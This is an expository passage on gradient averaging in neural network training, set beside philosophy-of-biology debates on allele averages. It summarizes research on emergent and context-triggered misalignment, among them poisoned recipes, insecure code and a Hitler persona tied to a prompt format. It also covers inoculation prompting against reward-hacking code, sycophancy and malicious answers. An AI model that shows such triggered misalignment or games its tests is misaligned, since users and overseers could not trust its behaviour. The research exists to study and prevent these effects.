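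Language models readily learn such cues. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. Training on narrow harmful data can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. This model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The harmless recipes had confined the effect of the poisonous ones to contexts involving fish or the sea, rather than cancelling it.

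### How much do gradients cancel?

Cancellation can be useful. Networks can memorize random labels, yet those trained on real data usually do well on new examples. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that averaging helps explain this. Similar examples have similar gradients, so the average gradient is strongest in directions that help many examples at once.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) measures this agreement by dividing the squared length of the average gradient by the average squared length of the individual gradients. The result is 1 if all the gradients are identical and 0 if they average to zero. For the 90 and 10 inputs, it is 0.01 ÷ 7.3, or about 0.0014. The loss would fall about 730 times as fast if every input had its own copy of the weight. But agreement doesn't reliably predict performance on new data. *Towards understanding deep learning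 with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes Chatterjee and a co-author, who call the connection "complicated".

In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023), Rosenfeld and Risteski studied unusual examples whose gradients are large and opposed. For instance, a blue background might be strong evidence of an airplane in some photographs and misleading in others. The opposing gradients can nearly cancel in the average, but Rosenfeld and Risteski argued that these examples still have a large influence on training, partly because they make the loss surface curve more sharply.

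Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured cancellation in language models with 14 million to 472 million weights. For any one weight, their formula is

cancellation = 1 − |sum of the slopes| ÷ sum of the slopes' absolute values

For the 90 and 10 inputs, cancellation is 1 − 10/170, or 0.94. Mircea and colleagues applied the same formula to changes in a language model's loss on individual tokens, the words and word fragments it predicts. Early in training, progress slows abruptly. During this slowdown, cancellation rose from 0.5 to 0.95 as improvements on some tokens increasingly came at the expense of others. That rise was enough to cut progress tenfold, while the typical size of the changes shrank by a factor of only 1.5.

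The average gradient approaches zero whenever training nears a minimum, so high cancellation doesn't always mean that something has gone wrong. The timing is better evidence of a problem, because cancellation rose sharply just as progress slowed.

The amount of conflict also depends on the network's other weights. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares networks learning to predict time series. In networks already trained on language, the gradients from different examples agreed from the first step. In networks with random weights, agreement stayed near zero until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, when the loss also began to fall.

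Even different wordings of one question can pull weights in opposite directions. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained models on tasks that each had several prompt templates. In two Llama models, the templates' gradients had conflicting signs on 57 to 64 percent of the weights. The gradients still had a good deal in common, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). This is possible because a count of signs treats tiny slopes the same as large ones.

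Sadrieh and Štefánik found that models usually coped better with unfavourable wordings when each batch used only one template. On the smaller Llama model, this gave a score of 0.363 on the worst template, compared with 0.210 when a single template was used throughout training. Putting every template for an example into the same batch worked less well, which they attribute to conflicting gradients. But such a batch also contains fewer different examples, which could contribute to the result. With very small steps of plain gradient descent, conflicting updates would cancel almost as fully over successive batches as within one.

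### Changing the average

If averaging lowers the majority's loss at a minority's expense, engineers can change how the inputs are weighted. A common method, Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains that this amounts to preparing for the least favourable mixture of groups the model could meet in use. At each step, the program raises the weighting of groups with high loss. If the 10 inputs had the higher loss and received all the weighting, the average slope would be +8 and gradient descent would lower the weight, which would raise the majority's loss.

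Group DRO requires the engineer to identify the groups in advance. A small group also gives the network few examples, which it can easily memorize. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes a medical data set with only five training scans from women with one type of lung cancer. The paper adds a penalty to keep the weight from concentrating on a single hard group, which can happen when the weighting changes quickly and the data set is small.

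Another method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each group's gradient. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) applies it to networks that learn several tasks at once. Suppose two tasks have gradients of (2, 0) and (−1, 1). A step against their sum, (1, 1), lowers the first task's loss but leaves the second's unchanged. PCGrad subtracts from each gradient the part that points against the other, which leaves (1, 1) and (0, 1). A step against their sum, (1, 2), lowers both losses.

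No such compromise exists with only one weight. PCGrad would reduce slopes of −1 and +8 to zero, so the weight would not move. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, and that its proof of convergence covers only two tasks. *SPICE* (2026) finds that conflicting examples often carry a lot of information, so discarding them altogether also has a drawback.

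### Inoculation prompting

Engineers can also alter an example's pull by changing the prompt that comes with it. In 2025 two groups independently described one such method, now called inoculation prompting. It applies to fine-tuning, in which engineers train an existing model further on examples of good responses. If the responses also show an unwanted trait, the engineers add a request for that trait to the training prompts. They leave the request out when the model is in use.

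Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and carried them over to other subjects. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never wrote in Spanish without that instruction, but still often used capitals. When the training prompts instead included an instruction to use capitals, the model tested without it still often wrote in Spanish but rarely used capitals.

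The slopes may explain why this works. Suppose a number *s* controls the probability *p* of answering in Spanish through the usual S-shaped curve. When the training answer is in Spanish, the slope of the standard language-model loss with respect to *s* is *p* − 1. If *p* is 1 percent, the slope is −0.99. If the instruction has raised *p* to 95 percent, the slope is only −0.05, so training changes *s* very little. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the pull toward capitals stays strong.

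Tan and colleagues also tested the method on emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on answers that cheated at tasks, and on odd tastes in art and music. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. The method also worked on a smaller GPT model and on Qwen models. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the harmful behaviour did not protect the model.

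Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four combinations of a useful skill and an unwanted trait:

| Model | Skill | Unwanted trait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7 billion weights | Writing Python code | Code that passes only the visible test | More correct solutions and less cheating |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Rating restaurant reviews | Higher ratings for any review that mentions ambiance | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
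| Gemma, 2 billion | Finding common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Most prompts stating that the user was right reduced agreement, usually at a small cost in accuracy |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | Persuasive replies | Abusive replies | Four of five prompts reduced abuse |

Later studies measured large reductions in misalignment from inoculation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three models with 6.9 billion weights. After harmful training, 6.6 to 7.3 percent of their answers were misaligned, but strong inoculation cut this to between 0.2 and 0.3 percent. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) write in *Inoculation Adapters* that Anthropic researchers reported a 75 to 90 percent reduction in the misalignment caused by cheating during production reinforcement learning.

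### Less pressure or a new cue?

Wichers and colleagues turned the idea of reduced pressure into a formula:

final trait = original trait + *k* × (trait in the data − trait with the instruction before training)

The final and original levels are measured without the instruction, and *k* measures how much of the training carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose a trait has a level of 10 out of 100 in the original model and 90 in the data. If *k* is 1 and the instruction raises the original model's level to 80, training raises the ordinary level only from 10 to 20. Training without the instruction would raise it to 90.

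In tests with GPT-4.1 mini, *k* was usually close to 1. The formula also explains a failure in which an instruction to be playful stopped the model from learning empathy, because playful answers already tended to be empathetic. In four of the five main cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that drew out more of the trait before training also tended to protect better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. The fifth case fits poorly because no instruction made the original Qwen2 model cheat at coding, yet some still worked well as inoculation.

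Another explanation is that the instruction works as a cue, like the fish in the recipes. The model may learn the trait but tie it to the instruction, so that the trait disappears when the instruction does. Riché and Warncke (2026) tested this in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* by training with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus. These suppressed some traits in most of their seven setups, though usually less selectively than inoculation did. Rewording the instruction in thousands of ways, which should weaken the cue, often brought back both the wanted and the unwanted trait. Riché and Warncke conclude that cues account for part of the effect, but not all of it when inoculation works well.

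Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested the pressure explanation more directly. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on malicious answers and found the direction in its internal activity that best separated malicious from harmless answers. At the start, the push from training had a cosine of 0.0122 with this direction. Inoculation reduced the cosine to 0.0023 and the average loss from 3.70 to 3.36, as the explanation predicts, while neutral prompts reduced neither.

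Grant and colleagues then removed the push along this direction throughout training, without any inoculation. The model still became almost as malicious, scoring 89.6 out of 100 instead of 90.0. Removing the remaining push in an inoculated model also made little difference. Reversing the push did prevent the trait, so the direction matters, but a near-zero push does not explain why inoculation protects the model. The model can apparently learn malice through other changes to its weights. The experiment rules out a simple version of the pressure explanation, in which one direction accounts for the whole effect, but inoculation could still work by reducing pressure in many directions at once.

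Their other results suggest that pressure and cues both matter. Irrelevant prompts left at least 95 percent of the malice, so a cue alone was not enough. But when the trait was sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, one fixed instruction reduced its score from 94.1 to 5.6 on average, while a random choice among three instructions reduced it only to 41.1. If reduced pressure were the whole explanation, three instructions that each asked for sycophancy should have worked nearly as well as one.

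Riché and colleagues found further support for the pressure explanation by supplying the unwanted trait without a prompt. They trained a small set of extra weights to produce the trait, attached them to the model during fine-tuning, and removed them afterward. This worked even for traits that no prompt could draw out, such as hate speech in a model trained to refuse it. Ordinary inoculation did poorly on those traits.

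### Traits that return

A trait that training has tied to a context can return when a similar context appears. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 questions answered as Adolf Hitler would have answered them. The model then gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the same distinctive format as those 90. To inoculate against this, they trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these called themselves Hitler at most 1 percent of the time when given no instruction. With the training instruction, the rate was close to 100 percent in the models where inoculation had worked. Some of them also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

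*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt is more likely to bring back a trait if it puts the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity in wording is a worse predictor. The evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviours in Qwen models.

Inoculation can also suppress the skill that engineers want. In one comparison in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), it cut a Qwen model's leakage of an unwanted trait from 0.887 to 0.285 on a scale of 0 to 1, but retention of the wanted trait fell from 89.7 to 19.3 percent. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) examines a variant that adds the instruction to only some of the examples. In the same comparison, this variant did better, with leakage of 0.137 and retention of 96.2 percent. Even suppressing the unwanted trait may not be enough, since *Why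 Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* finds that inoculated models rarely correct a user's false claim.

The method may suit reinforcement learning better than fine-tuning on ready-made answers. Mallen, a co-author of Wichers and colleagues' paper, notes that general instructions work well in reinforcement learning, whereas such fine-tuning needs specific ones. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so it produced any cheating it learns from while the instruction was present. Dubiński and colleagues found some support for this in fine-tuning. After GPT-4.1 learned from its own wrong answers to trivia questions, about 12 percent of its answers were misaligned when the training instruction was present, compared with 22 percent after it learned from another model's wrong answers.

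### When the average is a good summary

Two sets of inputs can have the same average slope for one weight and still change a network differently. If all 100 inputs had a slope of −0.1, gradient descent would raise the first weight by 0.01, just as it did when 90 inputs pulled against 10. But the average slope for *v*, the weight that acts on only 10 of the inputs, would be −0.01 instead of +0.8. Gradient descent would therefore barely change *v*, and the network would learn almost no difference in how it handles those 10 inputs.

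The average slope gives the change in average loss from a small step, but it describes the effect on every input only when the slopes are nearly equal. When they differ widely, an engineer needs the slopes for separate groups of inputs to find out which groups benefit and what distinctions the network is likely to learn.

Even those slopes describe only the contexts used in training, so engineers also have to test the finished model in others. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary conversation. Fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25 percent when the prompt asked for the answer as a string of Python code.

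## Does a gradient show what a parameter causes?

The average slope for a weight correctly predicts how a small step will change the average loss. But accurate prediction doesn't establish causation, since a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Philosophers of biology have argued since the 1980s about whether an average over contexts describes anything that an allele causes, and much of that argument applies to weights.

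Biologists can describe any case of natural selection by giving each allele a selection coefficient, a number that measures how much its fitness differs from that of the alternative. Several biologists concluded, on grounds of simplicity, that all selection is selection for or against single genes. Sober and Lewontin (1982), in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection*, replied that such a coefficient may be an artifact of the arithmetic. If an allele helps in some contexts and harms in others, it has no uniform effect, so the average may predict the allele's frequency without identifying a cause.

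### The sickle-cell allele

The standard example is sickle-cell anaemia. People with two copies of the sickle-cell allele have the disease, while people with one copy are usually healthy and have some protection against malaria. Suppose the fitnesses in a region with malaria are as follows:

| Genotype | Fitness |
|---|---|
| Two normal alleles | 0.9 |
| One of each | 1.0 |
| Two sickle-cell alleles | 0.2 |

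Replacing a normal allele with a sickle-cell allele adds 0.1 to fitness if the person's other allele is normal, and subtracts 0.8 if it is a sickle-cell allele. If the sickle-cell allele has a frequency of *q* and people mate at random, its average effect is

0.1 × (1 − *q*) − 0.8 × *q* = 0.1 − 0.9*q*

The average effect is +0.055 when *q* is 5 percent and −0.08 when *q* is 20 percent, which correctly predicts that selection moves the frequency toward one ninth, where the average effect is zero. At that frequency the allele's coefficient does not reflect any selection, even though one child in 81 is born with two sickle-cell alleles and a fitness of only 0.2. On Sober and Lewontin's view, selection here acts on pairs of alleles, and the coefficient for a single allele only summarizes the result.

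Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher defended the gene's point of view in *The Return of the Gene* (1988) by arguing that an allele's effect can be relative to a context, which includes the other allele at the locus. Being normal always adds 0.8 to an allele's fitness if its partner is a sickle-cell allele and always subtracts 0.1 if its partner is normal, so each allele has a uniform effect among copies with the same kind of partner.

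They also argued that an average over contexts can still be causal. The shallow-rooted plants make this plausible, since shallow roots raise fitness overall when 80 percent of the ground is wet. If a trait can cause success on average across mixed ground, it is hard to see why a gene couldn't do so across mixed partners. Doctors reason the same way about a drug that cures many patients and harms a few.

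Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, answers that this account of the allele depends on facts about genotypes. To calculate the fitness of a normal allele, Sterelny and Kitcher need the fitness of people with two normal alleles and of people with only one. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Lewontin himself proved in 1993 that biologists can build models from either allele frequencies or genotype frequencies. Lloyd objects that a biologist must still discover which interactions matter before writing the allele version, and that Sterelny and Kitcher offer no principled way to do so.

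Sterelny and Kitcher's view that an average can be causal is the stronger one. In Lee and Chow's experimental reading, an average effect is the result of substituting alleles, so it is causal for the population where the substitutions are made. But Sober and Lewontin are right that an average effect isn't a fixed power of the allele, since its sign changes with the allele's frequency and only the genotype fitnesses explain why.

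### Credit for good company

An average can also mislead because one type tends to live in better conditions. Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson made this objection to arguments about altruism. Suppose a species lives in two groups of 100, and everyone benefits from having altruists nearby:

| | Altruists | Offspring per altruist | Selfish members | Offspring per selfish member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
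| **Group 1** | 20 | 2 | 80 | 3 |
| **Group 2** | 80 | 5 | 20 | 6 |
| **Both groups** | 100 | 4.4 | 100 | 3.6 |

Each altruist has one fewer offspring than a selfish neighbour in the same group, but altruists average more offspring than selfish members overall because most of them live in the group with more altruists. Altruism spreads because that group outgrows the other. A biologist who saw only the last row might conclude that altruism benefits the individual, a mistake Sober and Wilson called the averaging fallacy.

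Winther, Wade and Dimond (2013), in *Pluralism in evolutionary controversies*, distinguish horizontal averaging, which is over other genes and environments, as with the sickle-cell allele, from vertical averaging, which is across levels such as individuals and groups. They trace disagreement about horizontal averaging to Fisher, whose average effects rely on it, and Sewall Wright. In Wright's theory, a species is divided into small local populations, so that successful combinations of alleles can spread by migration. An average over backgrounds leaves out those combinations.

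Okasha (2004), in *The “averaging fallacy” and the levels of selection*, found that the two objections, though they look alike, use incompatible tests for a bad average. Anyone who accepts Sober and Lewontin's test for alleles has to reject Sober and Wilson's test for groups, and vice versa.

Sober and Lewontin's test can conflict with Sober and Wilson's. Suppose each copy of an allele adds 0.1 to fitness, whatever its partner. Sober and Lewontin's test permits the average, because the effect is uniform. But we can also treat each organism as a group of two alleles. An organism with one copy of each allele passes them on equally often, so neither allele has an advantage over the other within any organism, and the whole advantage comes from differences between organisms. By Sober and Wilson's test, this is selection among groups, which the average for single alleles does not show.

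Okasha suggests a possible reconciliation, because "genic selection" has two meanings. It can mean competition between alleles inside one organism, as when an allele gets into more than half of the sperm, or selection among organisms that results from the alleles they carry. We therefore have no general rule against averaging that we could simply apply to neural networks. It is more useful to ask whether a gradient credits a weight for the effects of other weights, and whether it hides effects that have opposite signs in different contexts.

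### A controlled change

A gradient doesn't credit a weight with the effects of differences in other weights, because every other weight stays fixed. The survey of chopstick skill went wrong because people with different alleles also differed in upbringing. Two copies of a network that differ only in one weight have no other difference that could confound the comparison.

But a gradient can hide effects of opposite sign. In the example where the slopes for 90 inputs had the opposite sign to the slopes for the other 10, the average slope fails Sober and Lewontin's test. Sterelny and Kitcher's defence works here, since raising the weight slightly does lower the average loss on that mix of inputs, but it doesn't justify a general claim that the weight should be higher.

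A gradient also holds for only one background, as the two-weight network showed, and only for tiny changes. Engineers often have questions about much larger changes, such as what the network would do without a weight, or how much of its improvement during training came from that weight.

### Three answers for two weights

The two-weight network gives a different answer to each of these questions. Its loss is

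loss = ½ × (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)²

Suppose both weights start at 0 and end at 1. The loss falls from 0.5 to 0. (Gradient descent can't leave the starting point, because both slopes there are exactly zero, but if both weights start very slightly above zero it follows the straight line to the end.)

To find how much of the fall came through *w*₁, multiply its slope by its movement at each point on the path and add up the products. When both weights equal *t*, the slope for *w*₁ is (*t*² − 1) × *t*, or *t*³ − *t*. The credit is therefore

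−∫₀¹ (*t*³ − *t*) d*t* = ½ − ¼ = 0.25

The credit for *w*₂ is also 0.25, so the two credits add up to the whole fall in loss. But resetting either weight to 0 while the other stays at 1 makes the output zero and returns the loss to 0.5. Both slopes at the end are (1 × 1 − 1) × 1 = 0.

| Measure | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the end | 0 | 0 | Would a small change to this weight alter the loss now? |
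| Credit along the straight path | 0.25 | 0.25 | How much of the fall came through this weight's movement? |
| Cost of resetting to zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much worse would the finished network be if this weight returned to its starting value? |

All three rows are correct, but they measure different things, and an engineer who confuses them will make serious mistakes. A zero slope doesn't mean the network can do without *w*₁. Similarly, an allele that everyone carries accounts for none of the variation between people, yet losing it may be fatal. The effects of resetting each weight separately add up to 1.0, twice the total improvement, because the network needs both weights and resetting either one removes the whole benefit of the pair. Resetting both together removes only 0.5.

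The credits add up to the same total on every path, but each weight's share depends on the path. If *w*₁ rises to 1 while *w*₂ is still 0, the loss doesn't change, and *w*₂ gets all the credit when it rises afterward. If *w*₂ rises first, *w*₁ gets all the credit. Path credit therefore describes a particular training history, and a network with the same final weights could have a different one.

Adding the curvature corrects the prediction for resetting one weight, but not for resetting both. At the end, the curvature for *w*₁ is 1, so a change of 1 should raise the loss by ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5, which matches the actual increase from resetting it. For resetting both weights, the curvatures at the same point predict an increase of 2, four times the actual one. The interaction between the weights changes as they move, so predictions from even the exact slopes and curvatures at one point can be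 wrong for a large change.

### Credit in real training runs

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured path credit in real networks in *LCA*. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, multiplies each weight's movement in a training step by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. A weight "helps" if its movement lowers the loss and "hurts" if its movement raises it. They used slopes over the whole training set because slopes from the mini-batch that determined a step tend to exaggerate the step's benefit.

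The slope changes during a step, so they combined slopes from its start, middle and end:

average slope = (start + 4 × middle + end) ÷ 6

If the two-weight network moved from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in one step, these slopes would be 0, −0.375 and 0, and the formula would give −0.25, which is exactly right. The starting slope alone would predict no improvement. In real networks, Lan and colleagues would have overestimated the total fall in loss by between 75 and 4,250 percent, depending on the network and training method, if they had used only starting slopes. They kept the total error below 0.3 percent by combining the slopes and using smaller intervals where necessary.

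They trained four kinds of network to recognize handwritten digits or small photographs. Of the weights that had any effect in an average step, only 50 to 58 percent helped. No small group of weights accounted for most of the improvement. A typical weight helped in about half the steps and hurt in the other half. In ResNet, a photograph-recognition network, a weight reversed direction once every 6.7 steps on average. Large contributions, both helpful and harmful, were much more common than they would be in a bell curve.

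These figures show that a training step is a poor guide to an individual weight's value. Noise in the mini-batch, momentum from earlier steps and overly large steps can all move a weight the wrong way while the network as a whole improves. The figures don't mean that half the weights in a finished network are useless, because a weight that never moves gets no credit even if the network would fail without it.

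When the credit was added up for each layer in ten runs of ResNet with stochastic gradient descent, the first and last layers consistently hurt, while every other layer helped. If a layer's credit measured the effect of training it rather than leaving it untrained, freezing either of these layers at its random starting values should have improved the result. Freezing the last layer did improve it, but freezing the first did not, because the other layers, especially its neighbours, then helped less.

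Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer reacted too late to changes in the others. With the momentum they used, each update relied on information that was nine steps old on average. When they reduced this delay for the last layer only, that layer began to help, and it helped more as the delay shrank. But neighbouring layers helped less and eventually began to hurt. The credit for one layer depended on the timing of the others, much as the credit for *w*₁ depended on when *w*₂ moved. The experiments used small image networks, so the percentages may not hold for large language models. Still, the freezing tests are good evidence that path credit can't replace an intervention.

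### Splitting a network into removable parts

Credit for past improvement doesn't identify the parts that a finished network uses on a particular input. Researchers have recently tried to find these parts through parameter decomposition, which splits the network's weights into simpler sets that add up to the original weights. The aim is for the network to need only a few of these sets for any one input.

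*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that used gradients to estimate how much each part of a network mattered. Such attributions usually use the gradient of the network's output, not of the loss, so they don't vanish just because training has finished. They can still fail when removing a part is a large change. Suppose a unit's output equals its total input but can't exceed 1, and one part supplies its entire input of 3. A small change to that part has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero, but removing the part lowers the output from 1 to 0. The paper acknowledges that gradient-based attributions are somewhat accurate in many cases, but not always.

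Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, judge them more harshly, as often poor approximations of a part's real importance. They define importance by removal instead. A part is unimportant on some input if the network gives the same output however much of the part they remove, alone or together with other unimportant parts. A small trained network predicts an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for every part, and the program then keeps a random fraction of the part:

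fraction kept = *g* + (1 − *g*) × random number between 0 and 1

The method may remove up to 70 percent of a part with an importance of 0.3, but none of a part with an importance of 1. Training penalizes high importance, so a part keeps it only if removing the part changes the output. In tests on small artificial networks, the method recovered mechanisms that the researchers already knew.

Removing parts in many combinations matters because parts can cancel or back each other up. Suppose one part adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, which could suggest that neither matters, but removing either one alone changes it. If instead either of two parts is enough to produce the output, removing one has no effect, and only removing both shows that the network relies on them.

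Random removals may miss the combination that does the most damage. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary, a program that searches for the most harmful way to remove the supposedly unimportant parts. They applied the method to a language model with 67 million weights and found about 10,000 parts in use. The model needed an average of 205 of these at each position in a text.

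### Six parts or 150

Given the words "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of the model's parts that could make this prediction with everything else removed, and found six. Some carry information about the princess's sex to the next position, and others respond to the verb "lost". With only these six parts, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, and the model also predicted "her" after "The lady lost".

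Keeping these six parts intact is not always enough to cause the prediction. When the adversary chose how much of each remaining part to remove, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six parts promote "her" but can't counteract the parts that promote other words. This also explains how they could outperform the complete model, which also contains those competing parts.

The six parts are sufficient without the others, which are present in the real model. When the search had to find a set that could withstand the adversary, it kept 150 parts. Even then, the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443, so the larger set isn't a complete explanation either.

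In a second example, the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". In the complete model, removing what one early layer passes to that position from earlier symbols cut the probability to 0.015. When everything outside the reduced set of parts was removed, the same test left the probability at almost exactly 1. A researcher relying on that test would have concluded that the early layer was irrelevant. With the adversary, the test cut the probability to 0.021, close to the 0.015 in the complete model.

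Bushnaq and colleagues also removed the two parts that contributed most to the bracket, separately and together:

| Parts removed | Probability of the bracket | Fall in probability | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | – | – |
| First part | 0.158 | 0.389 | 1.24 |
| Second part | 0.243 | 0.304 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.046 | 0.501 | 2.48 |

The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability, as is usual for language models. The falls in probability when each part is missing alone add up to 0.693, more than the fall when both are missing, so the parts seem to overlap. But the corresponding rises in loss add up to 2.05, less than the rise when both are missing, so on this scale the parts seem to reinforce each other. Even the direction of an interaction can depend on the scale, and a researcher has to choose the scale before dividing the credit.

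### Which backgrounds should count?

The adversary applies a standard similar to Sober and Lewontin's. Removing a part has to be harmless in every combination the adversary can find, not just do little harm on average. Sterelny and Kitcher's reply also counts somewhat against this standard, because many of these combinations would never occur in the working model. A part might look important only because of a background that the adversary constructed.

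Bushnaq and colleagues accept that complete resistance to the adversary may not be desirable, but their model is far from achieving it. When the adversary had to use the same pattern of removals across a whole batch of text, the model's predictions changed fairly little after 20 search steps, but about 30 times as much after 160. Even without an adversary, the parts account for the model imperfectly. With only the parts marked as important on each input, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12 percent of its training. The method therefore provides much stronger evidence that simpler explanations leave something out than that its own list of parts is correct.

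Removing parts in every promising combination also takes a lot of computation, so researchers still use quicker scores. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves use slopes to trace how the parts influence one another, after using removal tests to choose which parts to include. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses a score that approximates how removing a part would affect a particular feature of the network's activity. It sums this score over a million words and word fragments to choose which pairs of parts and features to examine.

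Such shortcuts can work well. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) calculated how strongly each component of a model with 6.9 billion weights should influence later layers, then blocked components' signals to those layers in 156 tests. Within each layer, the scores ranked the components in nearly the same order as the damage from blocking them, with rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.90 for the two types of later layer (1 would be a perfect match). This is strong evidence that a score calculated without removing anything can identify the components that matter most. But each test blocked only one component, so the correlations don't show whether the scores would predict the damage from removing several together.

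## Can training select combinations of parameters?

Dawkins's coach rated rowers one at a time but could still end up with a crew that shared a language. Gradient descent also scores each weight separately, yet interactions between weights can determine which network it produces. Each step changes the slopes used in the next, and because steps have finite length, the slopes also change within a step.

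### Slopes that change each other

Slopes alone predict the change in loss accurately only for tiny steps. For larger ones, a better prediction adds second-order terms:

change in loss ≈ *g*₁*d*₁ + *g*₂*d*₂ + ½*H*₁₁*d*₁² + ½*H*₂₂*d*₂² + *H*₁₂*d*₁*d*₂

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the changes in two weights, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ are their slopes. The *H* values are curvatures, and the full table of them is the Hessian. The final cross term is the interaction between the weights. *H*₁₂ measures how much the slope for one weight changes when the other weight rises by 1.

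In the two-weight network with both weights at 0.5, *H*₁₁ and *H*₂₂ are 0.25 and *H*₁₂ is −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the interaction adds only 0.0007 to the fall in loss, but it also affects the next step. The rise in *w*₁ alone would have flattened the slope of the loss with respect to *w*₁ from −0.375 to −0.366, while the rise in *w*₂ alone would have steepened that slope to −0.393.

Over many steps, such changes can decide between whole groups of weights. Suppose a network has two routes from input to output, each with three weights:

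*y* = (*a*₁*a*₂*a*₃ + *b*₁*b*₂*b*₃) × *x*

The correct output is again *x*, so either route could do the whole job. The average slope for *a*₁ is

(*a*₁*a*₂*a*₃ + *b*₁*b*₂*b*₃ − 1) × *a*₂*a*₃

If every *a* starts at 0.1 and every *b* at 0.2, the first route supplies 0.1 percent of the correct output and the second 0.8 percent. The slopes for the second route are four times as steep, because each weight's slope depends on the other two weights in its route. The second route therefore grows faster and removes most of the error, which flattens the slopes for the first. With small steps, training ends with the second route supplying about 99.5 percent of the output. The program never compares the two routes, and training would also have succeeded with the first route alone.

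### Steps of finite length

Mathematicians call the path of gradient descent with infinitely small steps gradient flow. In the two-weight network, gradient flow never changes the difference between *w*₁² and *w*₂², so a network that starts at (5, 0.21) ends very close to (5, 0.2). A finite step multiplies that difference by

1 − (step size)² × (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)²

This factor is slightly below 1 as long as some error remains, unless the steps are so large that training breaks down. Finite steps therefore make the two weights more equal in size, although neither weight's slope measures how equal they are.

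Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked out the general effect. If the step size η is small, gradient descent closely follows gradient flow on a modified loss:

modified loss = loss + (η/4) × sum of the squared slopes

The extra term comes from the change in the slopes during a step. If *g* is the list of slopes, gradient flow would move the weights by about −η*g* + ½η²*Hg* in the time that one step represents. The actual step uses the starting slopes throughout and moves them by −η*g*. The difference, −½η²*Hg*, is what an additional slope of ½η*Hg* would produce. For the first weight, this additional slope is

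½η × (*H*₁₁*g*₁ + *H*₁₂*g*₂)

In the two-weight network at (0.5, 0.5), with η = 0.1, a weight's own curvature contributes −0.0047 to the correction, and its interaction with the other weight contributes +0.0094. The interaction is larger, so it determines the correction's sign, but the correction is small compared with the ordinary slope of −0.375.

The extra term penalizes places where the loss is steep. At the same loss, the sum of squared slopes is about 50 times as large near (10, 0.1) as near (1, 1). Barrett and Dherin found in experiments that this penalty biases training toward flat minima, where test errors are small. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses their formula to calibrate a method for inferring such hidden penalties from the path training takes.

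The penalty is zero when the slopes are zero, so it can't move a network that already fits every example perfectly, but noise in the recorded answers can. Suppose each recorded answer for the two-weight network is wrong by a random amount, typically about 0.5. The slopes then never settle at zero, and with a step size of 0.1 the difference between *w*₁² and *w*₂² shrinks by at least 0.25 percent per step on average. The difference therefore halves within about 280 steps, even if the average loss started at its minimum.

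### Bouncing between the walls

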